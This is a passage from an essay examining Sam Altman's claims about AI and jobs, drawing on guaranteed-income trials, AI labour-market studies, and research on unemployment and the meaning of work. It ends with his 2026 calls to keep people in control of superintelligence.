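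Miller and colleagues found that the payments greatly reduced stress and improved food security, but only briefly. Recipients went to hospitals and dentists more often, but their physical health showed no improvement in either their own reports or clinical tests.

The money also left households' net worth almost unchanged, according to *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). Recipients' savings and other assets seem to have grown modestly, but so did their debts. They spent at least $300 more a month, with the largest increases in housing, food and car expenses, and they moved to a new home more often.

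*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. The parents also reported more stress and developmental difficulties in their children, possibly because they were watching them more carefully. Most measures in the children's school records did not change.

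Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues (2026) found in *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* that the combined income of the people who lived with recipients fell by about $1,700 a year. Recipients' partners were less likely to win a promotion or move to a better job, but other household members were more likely to be in education or training.

The cash had no effect on political participation and changed few political views, according to the summary of another companion paper by Miller, in *New Research*. There was some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, even though they worked less.

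### What a household gained

A household that received $12,000 a year would bring in about $3,400 less from other sources, or 28 cents less for each dollar it received, so it would be about $8,600 a year better off. It would also have more free time, since participants and their partners together worked about two and a half hours less a week.

That may be too generous. The 28 cents come from an estimate that household income fell by $3,200 a year. Participants' survey answers showed a fall of $4,300, but Vivalt and colleagues scaled this down because a similar single question about individual income had shown a larger drop than more detailed data did. With the unadjusted figure, the household loses about $4,500, for a net gain of $7,500. In OpenResearch's simple averages for the third year, recipient households were only about $6,100 ahead of control households, including the payments to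 both groups.

By all three calculations, households kept at least half of the money as extra income. The government would also lose little tax from lower earnings, about 4 cents for each dollar paid out.

### "Less productive", or freer to choose

Many reporters and pundits concluded that guaranteed income makes people "less productive". In Fortune's *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted* (2024), the head of UpTogether, a nonprofit that runs such programmes, rejected this conclusion and attributed it to stereotypes about people in poverty. Researchers at OpenResearch say that the cash gave recipients more control over their lives. They describe a father, Nathan, who halved his 50-hour week to spend time with his four-year-old son. Shawn, who had been working 72 hours a week, took a break and spent most of it playing a game. Lisa took a lower-paid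 job with better prospects and was earning close to six figures two years later.

The two sides largely agree on how the payments affected working hours, but disagree about whether trading an hour of paid work for an hour of rest is a loss. In *On the UBI Paper*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that more work is mostly good, at least for now, though he adds that AI could change that. Vivalt and colleagues point out that recipients' own choices showed how highly they value time away from work.

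The case for choice is convincing on its own, because nobody made Nathan or Shawn work less. It is weaker when supporters add that people with more security will train, start companies or find better jobs. Some did, like Lisa, but on average recipients made no significant gains in any of these within three years. Economists affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research predicted the fall in work fairly accurately but were too optimistic about wages and education.

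If people were buying time that they valued, it is harder to explain why their gains in well-being faded. They may have got used to the extra time, as people often get used to better circumstances. Rhodes told The 19th (2024) that the useful question was what effect cash had in different places. "Asking if cash is good is kind of like saying, 'Is food good?'" she said.

### Other trials

Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2026) show in *Basic Income and Labor Supply* that, in standard models of job search, regular cash could make jobs last longer or shorter and could raise or lower employment. They also studied a randomised trial in Germany. In its first results, published in 2025, recipients worked about as much as the control group.

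American basic income pilots as a group look more encouraging at first than the OpenResearch trial. Corinth and Mayhew counted at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025 in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026). The pilots paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 randomised trials with published results on employment, recipients were on average 0.8 percentage points more likely to work than the control group.

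But only four of those 30 trials paid 500 people or more, and small trials measure employment poorly. If a trial has 100 people in each group and 70% of them work, its margin of error is about 13 points either way, which is too wide to reliably detect a fall of four points.

The size of the payment may matter too. The table compares the OpenResearch trial with three other randomised American trials that Vivalt and colleagues discuss.

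| Trial | Monthly payment | Duration | Total per recipient | Effect on work or earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch | $1,000 | 3 years | $36,000 | Employment down 4.1 points |
| Compton Pledge, California | $450 on average | 2 years | $10,800 | Moderate fall in income |
| Chelsea Eats, Massachusetts | $400 | 9 months | $3,600 | No significant effect |
| Baby's First Years, four cities | $333 | 6 years | $24,000 | No effect on mothers' employment |

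Earnings fell only in the two trials with the largest monthly payments. Four trials can't establish a rule, but few people could afford to leave a job for $333 a month. In a more recent California trial, the City of Alameda's *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study* (2026) found that recipients worked about as many hours as the control group, but fewer had full-time jobs and more worked part-time.

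Payments appear to reduce work much more when they are means-tested. Verlaat, Todeschini and Ramos (2025) found in *The employment effects of a means-tested guaranteed income policy* that recipients in Barcelona were 22% less likely to work than the control group after two years. Their payments shrank as their earnings rose, so taking a job raised their income by less than the wage. The effect was weaker for people whose payments shrank more slowly. The OpenResearch payments did not depend on earnings, and neither would those from Altman's American Equity Fund.

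*Guaranteed Income In The Wild* (Landry, 2024) also reviews the American pilots and offers explanations for their lack of "downstream effects", or changes in people's lives beyond the extra money. It still finds reasons to support guaranteed income. The OpenResearch results also give reasons to support it, since recipients could buy more and rest more even though their health and careers did not improve.

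### Why an AI economy would be different

Recipients got the money while employers were still hiring and wages for low-paid workers were rising quickly. Those who left a job could look for another. If AI replaced workers, they would lose their wages whether or not they wanted more free time. Average income in the control group was about $38,200 in the third year. Someone who lost all of that and received $12,000 would be about $26,000 a year worse off.

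Participants also knew that the payments would end after three years, which gave them a reason to stay employable. They stepped up their job searches in the final year, and after the payments stopped the gap in employment narrowed and was no longer statistically significant. With a permanent income, more people might stop working, or more might risk a long course of training. Bartik, Broockman and colleagues plan to analyse what happened to participants up to March 2026. In July they added the plan, *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*, to the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists record their trials.

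The pandemic makes the well-being results harder to interpret. Vivalt and her co-authors gave most weight to data from 2022 and 2023, when vaccines were widely available, so their estimates for work depend little on the worst period. But the improvements in stress and life satisfaction came in the first year of payments, which began in November 2020. Recipients may have got used to the money, or it may have helped them most during the worst of the pandemic.

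The thousand recipients, spread over 19 counties, were also too few to change local rents, prices or wages, and donors covered the cost. Paying $12,000 a year to each of America's 250 million adults would cost $3 trillion annually, which would have to come from taxes or shares. If all the tenants in a city had another $1,000 a month, landlords might take part of it by raising rents. Employers might have to pay more to fill unpleasant jobs, or might automate them sooner.

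Most of the recipients' neighbours received no payments and carried on as before. A person who stopped working in Dallas in 2022 still lived among people with jobs and could expect to return to work. The same free time might feel very different in a town where most of the jobs had gone.

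## Will people find new work and meaning?

Altman expects people who lose their jobs to AI to find new ones. When he explains why, he often treats three claims as one: that there will be paid work, that it will pay enough to live on, and that people will find their lives worthwhile. The claims are separate, since a pensioner may be content without a job and someone with two jobs may be unable to pay the rent.

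### Lamplighters and telephone operators

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that people would "figure out new things to do and new things to want", and gave the example of how jobs changed after the Industrial Revolution. A month later, according to Fortune (2025), he said that entire classes of jobs would disappear and new ones would replace them, because people "seem to want unlimited stuff" and want to be useful to one another.

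When a machine makes one product cheaper, buyers have money left for other things, and somebody has to make those. David Autor and colleagues found in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs of a kind that did not exist in 1940. Altman gave an example of a vanished job in *The Intelligence Age*, where he wrote that "nobody is looking back at the past, wishing they were a lamplighter".

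That comparison between people today and people long ago leaves out what happened to the lamplighters. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied a similar case in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). Between 1920 and 1940, American telephone companies replaced most of their operators, nearly all of them young women, with mechanical switches. Young women who came of age afterwards were just as likely to work, often as secretaries or waitresses. But ten years after the change, former operators were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and many who did work had lower-paid jobs.

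Altman told The Indian Express that people who panicked about jobs during the Industrial Revolution were "shockingly wrong", according to NE Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs*. They were wrong about the number of jobs but had a better case about pay. Between 1780 and 1840, a period long enough to span a whole working life, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%, according to the economic historian Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009). Altman does expect AI to bring "a painful adjustment" over the next few years, though he calls himself "not a long-term jobs doomer", Fortune (2026) reported.

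A blog post, *Where Sam Altman Gets It Terribly Wrong*, objects that many people today might gladly be lamplighters. It cites a Deloitte study in which 87.7% of workers had no passion for their work, and the anthropologist David Graeber's estimate that 40 to 50% of people do jobs they know are worthless. Graeber's figure is much too high. In *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (2022), Magdalena Soffia, Alex Wood and Brendan Burchell found that only about 5% of workers in the European Union thought their jobs were not useful. The Deloitte figure is also weaker evidence against Altman than it looks, since people can lack passion for a job and still be worse off without it.

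### Who would do the new jobs

The historical argument also assumes that people will do the new tasks better or more cheaply than machines. A power loom could not keep accounts, so a weaver's daughter could become a clerk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, replies that superintelligence would be better at everything except tasks people value only because a human performs them, and he expects AI to take all the other new jobs too. In chess, teams of humans and computers could beat computers alone for a while, but then the humans stopped adding anything.

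Economists argue that even if AI were better at every task, computing capacity would be limited, so it would make sense to use it for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. This principle, called comparative advantage, is a good reason to expect some paid work to survive. But it does not guarantee a living wage, even if there is a job for everyone. Suppose an AI agent can write a report for $2 and a person needs four hours to write an equally good one. An employer who cares only about the report will not pay the person more than 50 cents an hour.

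*Remote Labor Index* (Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests how close AI is to competing with people in this way. The researchers gave AI agents 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including animations, architectural plans and data analysis. On average, the freelancers had spent about 29 hours on each project and charged about $630, or roughly $22 an hour. Evaluators judged whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

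In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, succeeded on 41.3%, about twice the rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Those freelancers have not lost 41.3% of their income, because the index leaves out physical work and projects that require talking with the client, and clients who use an agent still need someone to find its failures. But the projects come from many trades, and the same general-purpose agent attempts all of them, so a displaced animator who retrains in data analysis would still be competing with it.

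### Jobs in the statistics

So far, AI has affected employment much less than that increase might suggest. The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. The comparison controls for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as higher interest rates, but the decline began soon after ChatGPT appeared, before most employers had time to replace anyone with it.

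Other studies find that AI has had little or no average effect on employment or earnings. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and could rule out changes of more than 2% in average earnings or hours. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 80% of the executives reported that AI had not changed employment at their firm over the previous three years, and the average forecast was that it would cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three. In *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but they did find some evidence that firms were hiring fewer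 young people for exposed jobs.

These results are compatible, because firms that need fewer people can stop hiring long before they lay anyone off. Beginners would then suffer first, and total unemployment would hardly change. All the data predate the agents of autumn 2026. They show that AI had not caused mass unemployment by early 2026, but they are little help in predicting the next few years.

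Altman's preferred example of new work is the start-up. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that on the a16z podcast on 6 December 2026, Altman described companies of two or three founders with a huge fleet of AI agents. He said they could not have operated at that scale a year earlier. This is good for the founders, but growing young companies have traditionally created jobs by hiring, and these companies hardly hire.

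### Work that people want from people

Altman's best argument would hold even if machines were better than people at everything. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that people have a "curious advantage" because they are "hard-wired to care about other people" and do not care much about machines. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but people still pay to watch humans play. Mowshowitz's exception for tasks that count only when a human does them could be large.

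Experiments partly support Altman. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin and colleagues showed more than 6,000 people sympathetic replies that AI had written. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. But this preference also gives companies a reason to hide their use of AI, and it creates jobs only if customers can tell who did the work.

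Most people want a human friend or priest, but many would rather have an AI than a human assess them. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. When the recruiter let applicants choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI.

In 2025, healthcare and social assistance, education, and leisure and hospitality provided about 55 million of America's 159 million payroll jobs, or just over a third. This is a generous count of the jobs in which human contact matters, since it includes hospital billing clerks and hotel laundry staff. The number could grow if goods become cheap and an hour of human attention does not, because Baumol's cost disease implies that people would then spend a larger share of their money on attention.

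But they would need money to spend. Suppose AI did all other work and American adults lived on the $13,600 a year that Altman's American Equity Fund might pay, a total of *D* = $3.4 trillion. If everyone spent a share *h* of their income on services from other people, and those people did the same with their earnings, total pay for human services would be *D* × *h*/(1 − *h*). The table shows how many jobs this would support at $48,000 a year.

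| Share of income spent on human services | Total pay | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1.5 trillion | 30 million |
| 50% | $3.4 trillion | 71 million |
| 70% | $7.9 trillion | 165 million |

At 70%, there would be more jobs than America has now, but households would have to pay for housing, food, energy and everything else with the remaining 30%. Shelter alone makes up about 35% of the consumer price basket today. At 50%, there would be work for fewer than half the number of people who have payroll jobs now. The calculation is crude, but it shows that the human-preference argument depends on the other two parts of Altman's vision. Prices, including rents, have to fall, and the wealth has to be shared. Without a fund, the customers would mainly be the owners of capital, and everyone else would compete to serve them.

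### Fake jobs and being needed

Altman argues that work can be satisfying without being necessary. He wrote in 2025 that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would say many of us have "fake jobs" and are playing games to entertain ourselves. He hopes the jobs people do a thousand years from now will look just as fake to us, and has no doubt that they will feel "incredibly important and satisfying" to the people doing them.

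Mowshowitz doubts that the farmer would be so puzzled. Once someone had explained modern jobs to him, he would probably see many of them as products of great luxury, like jobs at the king's court. Altman is still right that people can care deeply about work that nobody needs for survival, but the farmer's reaction doesn't show that people can do without being needed. An accountant knows that her clients would be worse off without her. If free software did her job equally well, that would no longer be true, even if she kept her title and office.

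Nearly everyone in Marienthal, an Austrian village built around a textile factory, lost their work when the factory closed around 1930. In *Marienthal* (1933), Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel described how the villagers borrowed about half as many library books after the closure, although they had almost unlimited free time. They also withdrew from clubs and politics, and the men lost track of how they had spent the day. The villagers were also very poor, so the study cannot separate the effects of idleness from those of poverty.

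In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed German workers over several years and found that losing a job reduced life satisfaction far more than the lost income could explain.

Unemployment also hurts partly because people lose status. *Changing Identity* (Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, 2014) found that long-unemployed Germans became much more satisfied when they retired, although their days hardly changed. They were no longer failing to do what others expected of them. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Andrew Clark, 2003) found that unemployment in Britain hurt less where more people were unemployed. Both results favour Altman, because if AI took most people's jobs, being out of work might no longer be shameful.

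Routine and the sense of being needed are harder to replace with money. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley and colleagues randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh into three groups. One was offered simple paid work for two months, another got the cash without the work, and the third got neither. Employment improved mental well-being substantially, but the cash alone did not. About two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a week without pay. Few places resemble a refugee camp, but because its residents may not legally take most jobs, it is closer than Dallas or Chicago to an economy without work.

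Retired people and lottery winners seem to contradict this, since many of them do well. Eric Bonsang and Tobias Klein (2012), in *Retirement and Subjective Well-Being*, found that Germans who chose to retire were about as satisfied with life as before, while those who had to retire were less satisfied. In Sweden, people who had won large lottery prizes were more satisfied with their lives 5 to 22 years later, according to Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini's *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020). Most Swedish winners kept working, though, so they had both the money and a job. Participants in the trial Altman funded received far less money, for three years, and their gain in satisfaction had faded by the second year.

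People may need only a little paid work for their well-being. In *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (2019), Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues used data on about 70,000 British adults and found that up to eight hours of paid work a week brought the mental-health benefits of having a job, with no clear gain from more. If that holds, sharing the remaining work widely could do more for people's mental health than leaving a minority in full-time jobs. One day's pay a week would not support a household, so people would still need a dividend.

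### Altman's change of emphasis in 2026

In April 2026, Altman still described the future mainly as an improvement in people's lives, writing in *Our principles* (2026) that most people could live "more meaningful lives" than most can today. In June, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" because it would be "unfulfilling" and "dangerous". They expected "deciding what is worth doing" to be a key long-term role for people.

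That role may be fulfilling, but it is hard to see who would pay most people to perform it. Shareholders, voters and parents decide what is worth doing, but they aren't paid a wage for it. In the same essay, Altman and Pachocki named building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals. They thought AI systems might do a significant fraction of the company's research, alongside its staff, by March 2028.

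Altman does not expect AI to make people idle. In 2025 he joked that he was still waiting for the four-hour working week that the Industrial Revolution was supposed to bring. In July 2026 he again told people not to expect one from AI, according to Zhidongxi's *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with the YouTube host Relentless. His prediction fits the past two centuries, when people used much of their new wealth to buy more goods rather than to work less, but it depends on somebody still wanting to hire them.

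By September Altman had changed his historical example. He told the United Nations that AI could be "more like a new Renaissance of creativity and discovery" or more like an Industrial Revolution "of upheaval and disarray". Fifteen months earlier, the Industrial Revolution had been his reason for optimism. Christopher Koopman (2026), who runs the Abundance Institute, thinks Altman has the history backwards. In *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*, he points out that an English builder's daily wage bought less food in 1600 than in 1475. Around 1800, one English child in three died before the age of five, compared with about one in 200 now. In his view, the Renaissance enriched patrons, and the kind of regulation Altman wants would give AI companies and officials the same power over everyone else that patrons had.

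Koopman is right about living standards, but Altman was also talking about how the change would feel. In December he acknowledged that the Industrial Revolution had brought material plenty, but said that repetitive factory shifts had made daily life feel less human, according to Ifeng's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the a16z podcast. The point about patrons is harder for Altman to answer. Renaissance artists depended on a few rich customers who wanted work made by people. Workers might depend on a few rich customers too if the economy employed people mainly because others liked their company.

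In the autumn Altman shifted his focus from what people would do to who would be in charge. *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 18 November he told The New York Times that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" and could happen by accident or design. On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. He added in a post, quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved.

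He called this a regretful conclusion for a "natural-born tech accelerationist", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*. He reasoned that people may find it harder to control what they cannot understand. He did not expect the limit to last forever, Sanders reported, because he thinks people will get smarter too.

Such a limit might keep people in control, but it would do little to protect their jobs. Companies could still run millions of copies of an AI that was never more capable than the best human professional, at a few dollars a task. Claude Fable 5.2 is not superintelligent at animation or architecture, yet it matches freelancers on 41.3% of projects. To protect wages, governments would have to restrict what companies use AI for, and Altman has not proposed that.

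On the same podcast, Altman criticised how his industry had presented the future. In Ifeng's translation, he said it had implicitly offered people material wealth in exchange for their freedom, agency and ability to shape the future, which sounded like an invitation to become a happy pet. He thought this was the wrong direction as well as bad communication. He also said that people are not especially happy when life is too comfortable, and that they want more choices and the chance to contribute at a higher level.

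The research on unemployment supports him on this, and it also counts against any plan that offers displaced workers only a payment. A pet is well fed but has no say in how much it gets. People living on a dividend would be in a similar position if they could no longer strike and so could not stop a government from cutting it.
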